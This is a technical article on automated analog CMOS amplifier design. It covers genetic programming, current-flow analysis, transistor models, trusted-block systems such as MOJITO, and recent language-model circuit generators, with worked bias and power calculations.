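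Hershenson, Boyd and Lee did not use evolution in *Optimal Design of a CMOS Op-amp via Geometric Programming*. Many amplifier requirements can be written as posynomials, which are sums of terms that each multiply a positive coefficient by powers of design variables, such as a transistor's width and length. Taking logarithms turns the problem into one where any local best solution is also the best overall, and a computer can find it efficiently. Maximum power can then be set as a strict limit, and within the formulas' accuracy, no other sizing of that circuit that meets the requirements does better.

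The method can also calculate the best possible trade-offs between power, gain and bandwidth, so an engineer can see how much gain another milliwatt would add. Koza's group lacked this information when it chose its penalty weights. But the engineer has to supply the topology first. Neither this method nor Tao and colleagues' algorithm had to find a better output stage, which the 30-milliampere amplifier probably needed.

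## How does current-flow analysis find badly biased circuits?

Current-flow analysis checks each path that steady current takes between the supplies. If a path breaks a design rule, the program corrects or rejects the circuit before simulating it. A penalty on supply current uses only the total, so it can't identify which component is responsible for an excessive current, and it misses a transistor that receives too little current.

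Sripramong and Toumazou (2002), in *The invention of CMOS amplifiers using genetic programming and current-flow analysis*, combined this analysis with genetic programming to evolve amplifiers. They call the design rules topology-independent, meaning they apply to any arrangement of components. Their abstract doesn't list the rules or criticise any earlier evolved circuit by name, but later descriptions of the method give its main steps. Langdon's *Genetic Programming Bibliography entries for Thanwa Sripramong* also lists Sripramong's 2001 doctoral thesis at Imperial College London, on evolving analog CMOS circuits.

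### Tracing and correcting a circuit

The search begins with an embryo, anything from a single wire to a complete operational amplifier, and mutates it to make the first generation. According to Campilho-Gomes and colleagues, the system builds circuits from single transistors, resistors and capacitors, and from ready-made blocks in a user-defined library.

The program follows the current through each candidate circuit and writes lists of how the components along the way connect. It corrects the circuit by editing these lists. It can change a connection or remove a part that is cut off from the rest of the circuit or has no effect on performance. The program then scores the surviving circuits, and the search continues as usual.

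A small example, not taken from the paper, shows what such a list can reveal. Suppose current flows from the supply through transistor A to the output, then through transistor B to ground. A third transistor, C, has its drain on the output, but its source connects only to the gate of a fourth transistor. A MOS gate takes almost no steady current, so C can carry almost none either. A program could detect this problem without a simulation, then connect C's source to ground or delete C.

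Koza's group handled bad circuits more crudely in 2004, when it removed candidates that drew too much current. Removing a circuit also discards whatever was good in it, while a correction can save a 20-transistor amplifier that has one bad connection. But correcting a circuit applies human design knowledge to it directly, so a good result is weaker evidence of what evolution can do alone.

### Two currents in series

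Another illustrative example, also not from the paper, has two MOS transistors in series between a 5-volt supply and ground. The upper one should deliver 10 microamperes and the lower one should draw 50. The output is the point between them, and it connects only to the gate of the next stage, which takes no steady current. Both transistors must therefore carry the same current, so they can't both carry their intended currents.

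The lower transistor gives way. It tries to draw more current than the upper one delivers, which pulls the output voltage down until the two currents match. This pushes the lower transistor out of saturation, the operating region in which the gate voltage mostly determines the current and the square law applies. A MOS transistor stays in saturation only while its drain voltage is at least as large as the gate voltage's excess over the threshold. Below that, in the triode region, the transistor behaves more like a resistor:

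I = KP · (W/L) · [(VGS − VTH) · VDS − VDS²/2]

Suppose KP is 20 microamperes per volt squared, the lower transistor is 125 times as wide as it is long, and its gate is 0.2 volts above the threshold. In saturation it would carry the intended 50 microamperes. If it carries only 10 microamperes, its drain voltage must be about 21 millivolts, far below the 0.2 volts that saturation requires.

The mismatch stops the circuit from amplifying. If both transistors have a λ of 0.02 per volt, the small-signal gain from the lower gate to the output is about 250 when the currents match, but only about 0.12 with this mismatch.

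| | Upper transistor's intended current | Lower transistor's intended current | Actual current | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty pair | 10 µA | 50 µA | about 10 µA | 0.12 |
| Lower transistor made five times narrower | 10 µA | 10 µA | 10 µA | about 250 |
| Upper transistor made five times wider | 50 µA | 50 µA | 50 µA | about 250 |

A penalty on supply current wouldn't remove the faulty pair, which draws no more than the first repaired version and only a fifth as much as the second. A gain requirement would penalise it, but low gain has many possible causes. Comparing the intended currents at the output immediately shows the cause, because 10 microamperes should arrive and 50 should leave.

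That comparison is easy only if the intended currents are known. In ordinary CMOS design they often are, because engineers set many of them with current mirrors. In a current mirror, one transistor carries a reference current, and others with the same gate-to-source voltage copy it in proportion to their width. If the reference transistor carries 10 microamperes, one five times as wide should carry 50. McConaghy and Gielen explain in *Genetic Programming in Industrial Analog CAD* that generating precise currents takes substantial resources, so designers make one or a few and copy them throughout the circuit. An evolved circuit may not contain any mirrors, and its transistors may get their gate voltages from all over the circuit. The program would then have to solve much of the circuit to find what each current should be.

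This fault can also cause trouble in simulation. If the two transistors were replaced by ideal current sources in SPICE, the circuit equations would have no solution because nothing could carry the 40-microampere difference. An evolutionary program might then give the circuit the same penalty score as a meaningless one. A check before simulation could identify the mismatch and perhaps repair it.

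### Choosing transistor sizes from currents

Once a program has assigned a current to each path, it can narrow down the transistor sizes. In saturation, ignoring the small effect of the drain voltage, the square law gives

W/L = 2I / [KP · (VGS − VTH)²]

With the same KP as before, suppose a designer wants every gate to be between 0.1 and 0.4 volts above its threshold. A transistor's width must then be about 6 to 100 times its length if it carries 10 microamperes, or about 31 to 500 times if it carries 50. A search that stays within these ranges wastes less time on sizes that cannot suit the assigned current.

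*Sizing Analog Integrated Circuits by Current-Branches-Bias Assignments with Heuristics* describes a separate but similar method. It finds current branches by recursively searching an incidence matrix, a table of which components connect to which points. It then uses the branches to set bounds on each transistor's width-to-length ratio before the sizing search begins. The paper tests the method on a transconductance amplifier sized by evolutionary algorithms and concludes that the bounds made biasing and sizing better and faster.

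This supports setting currents before transistor sizes, but the test was easier than Sripramong and Toumazou's. An engineer had already designed the amplifier's topology, so every branch had a purpose. In a freely evolved circuit, a branch may be there by accident, and sizing its transistors correctly would only make its current consumption more predictable.

### What screening can save

Checking a circuit before simulation matters because the number of possible connections grows quickly with the number of transistors. In a doctoral thesis on automated analog design, Meissner counts them with Bell numbers, which give the number of ways to divide a set into groups. Here each group is a set of terminals joined together. One three-terminal transistor has five possibilities, including the one with nothing joined. Four transistors have 12 terminals and about 4.2 million possibilities, before counting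 supply connections or transistor sizes. Many of these circuits contain no sensible path for current.

McConaghy and Gielen estimate how long a thorough search would take without such screening. They assume 100 million candidates, eight sets of operating conditions, ten random samples of manufacturing variation and one minute for each simulation. If accounting for the chip's layout makes each simulation ten times longer, a thousand 1-gigahertz computers would need 152 years. A screen that rejected nine candidates out of ten would cut this to about 15 years, which is still impractical.

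Correcting a circuit saves less time than rejecting it, because the corrected circuit still has to go through the simulator. But correction means more of the simulations go to circuits with some chance of working. Whether this shortens a run depends on how often the corrections are right, and a bad correction could repeatedly undo a necessary evolutionary change.

### Results and their limits

Sripramong and Toumazou report "a promising improvement" in operational amplifier design, which they say makes automated design with genetic programming much more practical. The abstract gives no gain, bandwidth or power figures. Campilho-Gomes and colleagues describe the specifications of the resulting amplifiers as very interesting, also without figures, and not every run succeeded.

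Other parts of the system could also have improved the results, so a controlled comparison is needed to show how much current-flow analysis contributed. A run that starts from a complete operational amplifier has a great advantage over one that starts from a wire, and the library supplies further human designs. A fair test would repeat the runs with the same embryo, library and number of simulations, but without the analysis. It would also include the power and operating point of each finished circuit, since higher gain alone wouldn't show that the biasing had improved.

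Even in successful runs, the method couldn't reliably distinguish saturation from the triode region, which is the distinction that matters in the 10- and 50-microampere example. A likely reason is that the boundary depends on the drain and gate voltages, which a list of connections doesn't contain. A second check, after SPICE has found the operating point, could catch many of the faults that the first one missed.

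### Would it have caught the earlier faults?

Current-flow analysis was designed for CMOS circuits, but its basic reasoning also applies to the bipolar circuits that other groups evolved. It would probably have been most useful for the 40 dB amplifier that drew 30 milliamperes in Koza's 2004 run. If resistor R1 carried nearly all of that current, tracing the current from the positive supply through R1 and transistor Q5 would have revealed the path.

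Fixing the amplifier would have been harder, because a larger R1 would also have weakened the output. The program would have needed a rule that replaced the whole output stage, a much bigger change than repairing a connection.

The fault in NASA's 85 dB amplifier is less obvious because it doesn't show in the connections. An output stage is supposed to have a path from the supply into the load, but in this amplifier 0.544 amperes flowed along that path with no signal. A program can detect this only by calculating the current and comparing it with a limit.

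Tracing connections might have worked better than measuring currents for Slezák and Petržela's cube-root circuit. A program that listed every possible path could have flagged the one that runs between the supplies without a resistor, even though almost no simulated current flows along it. But a program that treated reverse-biased junctions as permanently blocked, as a simple current tracer might, would have missed this path, as the simulator did.

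### Sound circuits that break simple rules

Human designers know which operating region they intend for each transistor. McConaghy and Gielen call the resulting requirements whitebox constraints, and write that genetic programming has none because it makes no assumption about any transistor's region. Their claim fits Koza's method but is too broad for current-flow analysis, which tried to identify operating regions, although identifying a transistor's region doesn't establish that the transistor should be in it.

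A rule that every transistor must be saturated would reject some good circuits. A MOS transistor used as a switch normally conducts in the triode region, and designers also use triode transistors as adjustable resistors. Many two-stage amplifiers have one of these resistors in series with a capacitor to keep the amplifier stable. The capacitor blocks steady current, so a program that removed every part without a steady current would delete both the transistor and the capacitor. The amplifier's steady gain wouldn't change, but it might oscillate when feedback was connected around it.

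Rules can also favour one design style over another. Meissner discusses an exhaustive search by Klumperink and colleagues that treats each MOS transistor as a current source controlled by its gate voltage. Meissner considers this reasonable only for transistors in saturation with gate voltages well above the threshold. Rules based on the same assumption could reject low-power circuits that work below the threshold, or give their transistors the wrong sizes, even though such rules are meant to remove wasteful circuits.

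An experimenter can write exceptions for switches, capacitors and low-power transistors. But each exception makes it easier for a useless part to survive evolution, and the rules become less independent of topology as they depend more on the purpose of a particular arrangement.

### Faults that leave the currents in balance

A circuit can pass every check on its intended currents and still fail after manufacture. In the repaired pair, each transistor carries 10 microamperes. McConaghy and Gielen put the random mismatch within a chip at 1 to 2 per cent, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for variations between chips and between production runs. A 1 per cent mismatch makes the two currents differ by 0.1 microamperes. With a λ of 0.02 per volt, the output has to move by about 0.25 volts to make them equal again. A 10 per cent difference would move the output by about 2.5 volts, enough to take it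 from the middle of a 5-volt supply to one end and push a transistor out of saturation.

Designers deal with this partly through topology. They use matched structures whose behaviour depends on the ratio of two sizes, so that variations affecting the whole chip largely cancel, and feedback to hold the output steady. A rule that compares only the intended currents can't distinguish such a circuit from one whose currents only happen to balance. It would also have to include the expected variation in each current and an estimate of how far the output would move.

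McConaghy and Gielen list Sripramong and Toumazou's system among several, including Koza's and Lohn's, that modeled the design problem less thoroughly than commercial circuit-sizing tools. They consider the lack of a good model of manufacturing variation the biggest deficiency of evolutionary methods in general. Current-flow analysis doesn't supply one. It also doesn't account for unwanted capacitance between wires, which appears only once a circuit has a physical layout.

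Current-flow analysis also can't guarantee that a transistor will behave as simulated. According to McConaghy and Gielen, SPICE's transistor models have known faults, such as abrupt changes between operating regions, and designers deliberately avoid the conditions where they expect trouble. An evolutionary search can produce circuits that operate in those conditions unless a rule excludes them. They give the example of designs that perform well in simulation but use too many long, narrow transistors. The analysis can miss this problem because the currents in such a circuit can still balance perfectly. The experimenter has to notice it, add a limit on transistor dimensions and run the search again. The next run may then produce a design with a different fault that no rule covers.

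## Do realistic CMOS models and trusted building blocks solve the problem?

An experimenter can change the parts and tests the search uses instead of writing a new rule for every fault. A realistic device model gives the search fewer idealisations to exploit. A library of proven subcircuits keeps many badly biased arrangements out of the population, and a programmable chip replaces simulated transistors with real ones. Even with all three, the experimenter still has to set a power limit.

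### From the simplest MOS model to a 130-nanometre process

Campilho-Gomes and colleagues evolved CMOS amplifiers with both a simple and a realistic transistor model. They gave the search individual transistors and resistors rather than ready-made blocks because they hoped to find new topologies.

Their first amplifier had a target gain of 40, or 32 dB, and used the Level 1 model with channels 10 micrometres long and a few of the default parameters replaced. Setting λ to 0.04 per volt restored a limit on gain, so a transistor whose gate is 1 volt above the threshold can amplify by at most 50. They also made p-type transistors conduct less well than n-type ones, as in reality. Gomes, the lead author, explains in the doctoral thesis *Automated Flat Circuit-Level Topology Generation* (2024) that the default model often gave unrealistic operating points even for simple circuits. The new values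 brought those operating points closer to BSIM3's, but Gomes warns that other results may still differ.

The search first optimized for gain with little distortion, then put more weight on using few components, and finally on using little transistor area. After 5,642 iterations, it produced an amplifier with five transistors, one resistor and a gain of about 39.

The 40 dB amplifier took much more work. Gomes found BSIM3 too slow for a search from scratch, so the early runs used the simpler Level 3 model, with half-micrometre channels and supplies of plus and minus 5 volts. The first 77 runs failed. The 78th produced a 35 dB amplifier with a largely useless network of resistors and capacitors attached. Gomes started further runs from this circuit, lowering the supply voltage in steps and introducing BSIM3 with parameters close to those of a 130-nanometre process. The search kept changing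 the topology during these runs, from four n-type transistors and one p-type in the 35 dB circuit to three n-type and two p-type in the finished amplifier.

Campilho-Gomes and colleagues then evaluated the amplifier in Spectre, a commercial simulator from Cadence, using a standard 130-nanometre technology. With a 10-picofarad load, it had a gain of 102 and a gain–bandwidth product of 70 MHz. This is a stronger check than the one Koza's group made with MicroSim, which probably had the same device models as the original search. But Campilho-Gomes and colleagues report only the Spectre results for the finished circuit, so readers can't tell how much they differ from the results that guided evolution.

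| | 32 dB amplifier | 40 dB amplifier |
|---|---|---|
| Model during evolution | Level 1 | Level 3, then BSIM3 |
| Channel length | 10 µm | 0.5 µm |
| Supplies | ±5 V | ±0.8 V |
| Gain | about 39 | 102 |
| Current from each supply | 0.81 mA | 0.24 mA |
| Transistor area | 17,000 µm² | 66.5 µm² |

The table can't show how much of the improvement came from the better model, because the supplies, channel length and load resistors also changed.

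### How much power the 40 dB amplifier uses

Campilho-Gomes and colleagues report a figure of merit of 1,436, which they define as

figure of merit = gain–bandwidth product × load capacitance / power

with the three quantities in megahertz, picofarads and milliwatts. Rearranging it gives the power:

power = 70 × 10 / 1,436 = 0.49 milliwatts

The thesis also gives a supply current, which doesn't match its power figure. Drawing 243.6 microamperes from each 0.8-volt supply uses 0.39 milliwatts. The same current from two 1-volt supplies would use 0.49 milliwatts, so the figure-of-merit calculation may have used the wrong voltage. If 0.39 milliwatts is right, the figure of merit should be about 1,800.

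Both values are far smaller than the 900 milliwatts that Koza's 40 dB amplifier of 2004 could use. That amplifier ran on a total of 30 volts and had to meet more requirements, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two methods.

The current is also physically plausible. If one stage provides all the gain, achieving a gain–bandwidth product of 70 MHz into 10 picofarads requires a transistor whose current changes by 4.4 milliamperes for each volt at its gate. Dividing that by the amplifier's total current gives 18 per volt, which is below the maximum of about 39 per volt for a conventional MOS transistor. BSIM3 represents this limit, but Level 1 doesn't.

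### Limits on current and a supplied bias network

The program multiplied together partial scores, including those for supply current, input current, component count and transistor area. In Gomes's run for a simpler 20 dB amplifier, the desired current from each supply was 4 milliamperes, with a weight of 0.25. A circuit that drew exactly 4 milliamperes got a partial score of 0.98 for that supply, and one that drew 40 got 0.33. The two supplies had separate scores, so drawing 40 milliamperes from both cut a circuit's total score to 11 per cent of what it would otherwise have been.

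Once the current was below the desired value, reducing it further barely improved the score. A drop from 4 milliamperes to 1 could raise a partial score by less than 2 per cent.

Gomes began the 40 dB search with the same 4-milliampere limit, which allows 40 milliwatts at plus and minus 5 volts. The finished amplifier uses about a hundredth of that, so the limit doesn't explain its low power. The lower supply voltages account for a factor of about six. The area penalty probably also helped, since a narrower transistor carries less current at the same gate voltage.

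The input-current limit was 100 nanoamperes, which mainly discouraged circuits that connected the input to a resistor or to a transistor's source or drain instead of to a gate.

The experimenters also supplied a bias network that evolution could not change. It consisted of an ideal 100-microampere current source and two transistors, one of each polarity, that carried this current. The search could make a current mirror by connecting a new transistor's gate to the bias transistor of the same polarity, so it did not have to evolve a reference current. The network therefore gave the search a small amount of design knowledge. As with Koza's 2004 amplifier, a builder would have to replace the ideal source with a real circuit.

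The 40 dB amplifier doesn't use the network, so its current doesn't depend on an ideal source, but it also has no reference to hold that current steady.

Limits on current didn't guarantee a sensible operating point. The score for the 32 dB amplifier didn't include output offset, and the output rested at −3.34 volts. Two 20-kilohm load resistors connected the output to the supplies, so the upper one carried 0.42 milliamperes, about half the amplifier's supply current, rather than the 0.25 milliamperes it would have carried with the output at zero. Dividing the offset by the gain gives an equivalent input error of 85 millivolts, hundreds of times larger than in the high-gain amplifiers of the 1990s.

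Gomes penalised offset when evolving a later 38 dB amplifier, whose output rested at −0.95 volts. The penalty had to have a low weight because preliminary runs showed that it could badly disrupt the search.

### Variations that the better model didn't test

A process model describes a typical transistor from a factory, but the transistors on every chip differ a little from it. Designers therefore repeat their simulations at process corners, which are sets of parameters for unusually fast or slow transistors, and at different temperatures and supply voltages. Campilho-Gomes and colleagues left out corners, random variation and layout.

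These omissions matter for the 40 dB amplifier because a change in the input transistor's threshold has about the same effect as a change in the steady input voltage. With a gain of 102, an 8-millivolt shift would move the output by 0.8 volts, from the middle of the supply range to one end. Thresholds can vary by tens of millivolts between production runs. Feedback could correct much of this error, but the published results don't include a test of that.

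The thesis lists an input offset of −6 millivolts beside the amplifier's distortion figure. Gomes probably applied this offset to bring the output to a suitable level. It corresponds to about 0.6 volts at the output, so this amplifier apparently needed careful adjustment even with nominal transistors.

Testing at process corners would not have been enough. McConaghy and Gielen consider corners suitable only for digital design, because the extremes of transistor speed don't necessarily produce the extremes of an analog circuit's performance. They describe a more accurate model that uses eight random variables per transistor, which would mean 40 variables even for the five-transistor amplifier.

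Gomes proposes, but hasn't tested, a way to use a detailed model with less computation. The program would normally simulate candidates with Level 1, occasionally repeat a simulation with BSIM3, and give a poor score to any circuit that behaved very differently under the two models. This would penalise circuits that depend on the simple model's idealisations. It could also discard good circuits that operate in a region Level 1 describes badly, such as below the threshold voltage.

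### Why chip designers distrust new topologies

McConaghy and Gielen wrote in 2005 that industry wasn't using genetic programming to design topologies at all, even though Koza's group had used it to re-create patented circuits. They first pointed to how expensive a mistake is. To manufacture a chip, a company needs a set of masks, which define the patterns on the silicon and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. If the chip doesn't work, the company has to revise the design and pay for new masks. The delay can cost even more, because a competitor may reach the market first.

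An unfamiliar topology makes such a failure more likely. Designers prefer circuits that others have manufactured and tested in several generations of technology, and when they need a new topology, they usually modify an old one. They also know roughly how a familiar circuit will look on the chip and which unwanted capacitances will matter. According to McConaghy and Gielen, an evolved circuit would need an explanation of how it works, formulas for its behaviour and eventually a successful test on silicon.

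Faster computers don't necessarily bring this closer, because each new generation of chips also has new effects to simulate. McConaghy and Gielen give the example of electrical noise that travels through the silicon, which took half an hour to model on four processors. That is 120 times the processor time of the one-minute simulation they assumed when they estimated a 152-year search. Smaller transistors also need lower supply voltages, so some trusted topologies stop working because the voltage is too low for their stacked transistors.

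### Building only from trusted blocks

McConaghy and Gielen later helped develop MOJITO, a system that avoids most of these objections by giving up free topology design. *Trustworthy Genetic Programming-Based Synthesis of Analog Circuit Topologies* (McConaghy, Palmers and colleagues, 2011) describes the system, which builds amplifiers only from blocks that experts have specified and trust.

MOJITO organises the blocks as a grammar, a set of rules for what each part may contain. Suppose, as an invented example, that an amplifier must have an input stage, a load and an output stage, and the grammar has 10, 8 and 12 versions of these parts. That gives 960 topologies. If some versions contain a current source that can take several forms, the number grows quickly, but every topology still has the same overall plan. A transistor's source can't be connected only to another transistor's gate, because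 no rule produces that connection.

An evolutionary search then chooses among the versions and sets their sizes. It treats the requirements as separate objectives instead of combining them into one weighted score. A circuit stays among the best if no other circuit is at least as good on every objective and better on one. When power is an objective, the engineer gets a range of designs to choose from that trade power against gain or speed. The search also separates candidates by age, so that new designs don't have to compete immediately with designs that have evolved for many generations.

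McConaghy and colleagues searched more than 100,000 one-stage and two-stage op amp topologies and report results comparable to human designs and run times orders of magnitude shorter than those of open-ended systems. That is a large number of topologies for a designer to consider, but a tiny fraction of those an unrestricted search could cover.

They call the resulting circuits "trustworthy by construction". This reasonably describes the topology, but not everything else about the amplifier. A trusted current mirror with badly chosen sizes can still waste power or leave saturation, and an idealised device model would still exaggerate the gain.

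Building blocks limit novelty. MOJITO can find a combination of blocks that nobody has tried, but it can't use a new kind of input stage unless an expert adds one. Campilho-Gomes and colleagues make the same criticism of DARWIN, a system that Kruiskamp presented in 1995. It also evolved CMOS op amps from blocks, and its results stayed close to classical topologies. This remedy was therefore available before Koza's group published its first evolved amplifiers. The lack of novelty is hardly a drawback for someone who needs a working amplifier, and matters mainly to researchers who want to know whether evolution can invent circuits.

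A trusted block doesn't help as much if the search can wire it freely. Parish tried to evolve a filter from individual transistors, resistors and capacitors, and none of five runs met the target within 1,000 generations, although the best came close. When Parish replaced the transistors with a complete op amp, all five runs for the same filter succeeded within 20 generations, most in under an hour.

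The best of these filters had three op amps connected by tangled positive and negative feedback loops, and Parish saw no resemblance to a human design. The target was a Sallen–Key filter, a standard circuit that needs one op amp. The evolved filter would therefore use about three times as much op-amp power at rest, which the score didn't include. MOJITO's rules for connecting blocks are probably as important as the blocks.

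### Scoring circuits on real transistors

A programmable transistor array is a chip whose transistors connect through electronic switches. The evolutionary program sets the switches, applies a test signal and measures the output, so it needs no device model. Trefzer used such an array in a 2006 doctoral thesis at Heidelberg. According to Campilho-Gomes and colleagues, Trefzer compared several evolutionary algorithms on logic gates, comparators, oscillators and very simple op amps, with transistors as the only components.

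The op amps resembled simple differential input stages. Trefzer conceded that the search had found no groundbreaking design, but was impressed that evolution had found this stage without prior knowledge of analog design. Koza's group had supplied this balanced stage ready-made in 2004, so Trefzer's result is good evidence that evolution can arrive at sound biasing.

Real transistors have a finite output resistance, heat up, and break down at high voltages, even if the experimenter forgets to model these effects. A circuit like Slezák and Petržela's cube-root design, which puts far too much reverse voltage across its junctions, would probably fail its first test on bipolar hardware.

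However, the search can adapt to the particular chip. The chip's transistors have one fixed set of mismatches, and a circuit may work only because two transistors happen to differ in a useful way. The evolved circuit can also depend on the resistance of the switches. If a closed switch has a resistance of 1 kilohm, a current of 100 microamperes loses 0.1 volts across it, and the circuit might stop working without that loss when ordinary wires replace the switches. Thompson's temperature-sensitive tone detector shows that this concern is realistic.

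Testing each candidate on several chips at several temperatures would remove many of these accidents but require more measurements. Power still has to be measured separately, because a real chip will overheat if a circuit draws far too much current, but it will still run an amplifier that uses ten times more than necessary.

### Parish's case against genetic algorithms

In a 2010 thesis, Parish questions whether evolution is a suitable method at all. A genetic algorithm selects circuits for their behaviour but can change only their structure: the components, values and connections. The method works well if a small change in structure usually causes a small change in behaviour, because the search can then improve a circuit step by step.

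Parish tested this by altering a simple filter, either changing a component's value or type, moving one connection, or swapping part of the circuit with another part. Slight changes in value had little effect, but most other changes disrupted the filter badly. Parish concluded that the search often can't follow a gradual path to a good circuit, and that it becomes more like random guessing as the link between structure and behaviour weakens.

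Parish then judged genetic algorithms by four requirements for a useful design tool. The algorithms are highly automated and can in principle handle many kinds of circuit. But they often fail to find a solution, and even simple filters could take days, longer than an experienced engineer would need. Parish therefore considered them poorly suited to analog design with few or no constraints and recommended restricting them to known good subcircuits.

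Parish also writes in the thesis that any aspect of a circuit the score doesn't measure is "essentially left to chance". One of the evolved filters had a frequency response of the right shape but weakened the wanted signals by the wrong amount, because the score measured only the shape. Parish expected that adding requirements to fix this would make circuits even more sensitive to change and the search harder. Gomes's trouble with the offset penalty fits this prediction.

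Parish's experiments were small, however. He used two desktop machines and populations of 500, so a full run processed about 500,000 candidates, compared with roughly 70 million for Koza's 60 dB amplifier. The failed transistor runs don't show what a larger search would have achieved. The sensitivity experiments also used a filter with very few components. Parish extends their result to analog circuits in general, which is plausible but unproven.

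Gomes's later work gives Parish some support and suggests a partial answer. Parish had noticed that evolved circuits often contain redundant components, and argued that these protect the circuit, since changing one of three parallel capacitors does less harm than changing the only one. In Gomes's 38 dB run, the best candidate grew to about 70 components early on, but the finished amplifier had seven. The program kept the penalty on components low until it found a working circuit and then raised the penalty, so the search could benefit from redundancy without leaving it in the final design.

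The method remained unreliable. Besides the 77 failures before the 40 dB amplifier, Gomes made several tens of attempts at the 38 dB one, and very few succeeded. The successful run took nearly three days on 16 processor cores. Gomes doesn't know whether the algorithm or the available computing power was the limit, and says this kind of synthesis arguably takes too much computation for standard computers. Parish reached a similar conclusion, though Gomes is more optimistic about the method's future.

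### Language models as circuit designers

Much of the recent work on topology uses language models and other neural networks that learn from existing circuits. Their designers face the same choice between trusted blocks and free design. According to the overview in *PowerGenie* (2026), a paper on power converters, some generators select or adapt expert-verified templates and can't go beyond them, while others build circuits from scratch. One of the latter, EVA, learns from a fixed set of circuits with known performance, and *PowerGenie* reports that this leads to mode collapse, in which a model produces too little variety.

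How often these systems succeed depends on what their developers count as success. *AnalogToBi* (2026) describes a generator that aims for electrically valid circuits without evaluating how they operate. A second neural network checks whether each circuit looks like the requested type. The developers simulated some circuits, including an op amp, after picking out promising ones by hand. The op amp shows that the generator can produce a plausible amplifier, but hand-picked examples can't show how often it does.

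*AaLLM* (2026) reports generating 50 topologies for each of 24 op amp specifications, and all 1,200 were structurally and electrically valid. A circuit counted as electrically valid if SPICE found a solution and the gain was positive in decibels, meaning that the output was larger than the input. Koza's group had a stricter requirement in 2004, when it gave a circuit little credit unless its gain reached 10 dB. NASA's 85 dB amplifier would pass the *AaLLM* test despite using more than 8 watts.

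The test is still informative, because SPICE couldn't simulate most of the random circuits in Koza's first generations. But it measures only the topology generator, before the system has sized the transistors to meet a specification, so the 100 per cent is not a success rate for finished amplifiers.

*SAFTAC* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a much stricter definition of success. A language model writes a netlist, and a separate program searches for the best component values. A design succeeds only if it passes a check of its connections, runs in the simulator and then meets every target specification. The specifications can include power consumption, which then acts as a hard limit.

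They also use the simulator in training. The model first learns to describe circuits, fill in missing components and correct failed designs. It then trains on design tasks, with rewards based on the full set of checks. With a relatively small open model and five types of circuit, this method beat the strongest commercial language model they tested by 15.9 per cent when each model had one attempt, and by 7.8 per cent when each could revise its design using the simulation results.

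A model trained on rewards from a simulator can learn to produce circuits that the simulator overrates, the same risk that evolution faced. AutoCircuit-RL instead trains a second model to predict how good a power converter circuit is. This may require fewer simulations during training, but the predictor can also make mistakes that the generator learns to exploit.

To set achievable targets, Huang and colleagues sized existing circuits in SPICE and recorded combinations of gain, power and other quantities that those circuits could reach. Their 8,626 tasks come from only 114 netlists, or about 76 tasks per netlist, so the specifications vary far more than the topologies. The targets are also only as realistic as the transistor models used in the simulations. If a model exaggerates how much gain a transistor can give at low current, the power target for that gain will be too low for any real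 circuit to meet, although a simulated circuit can still meet it.
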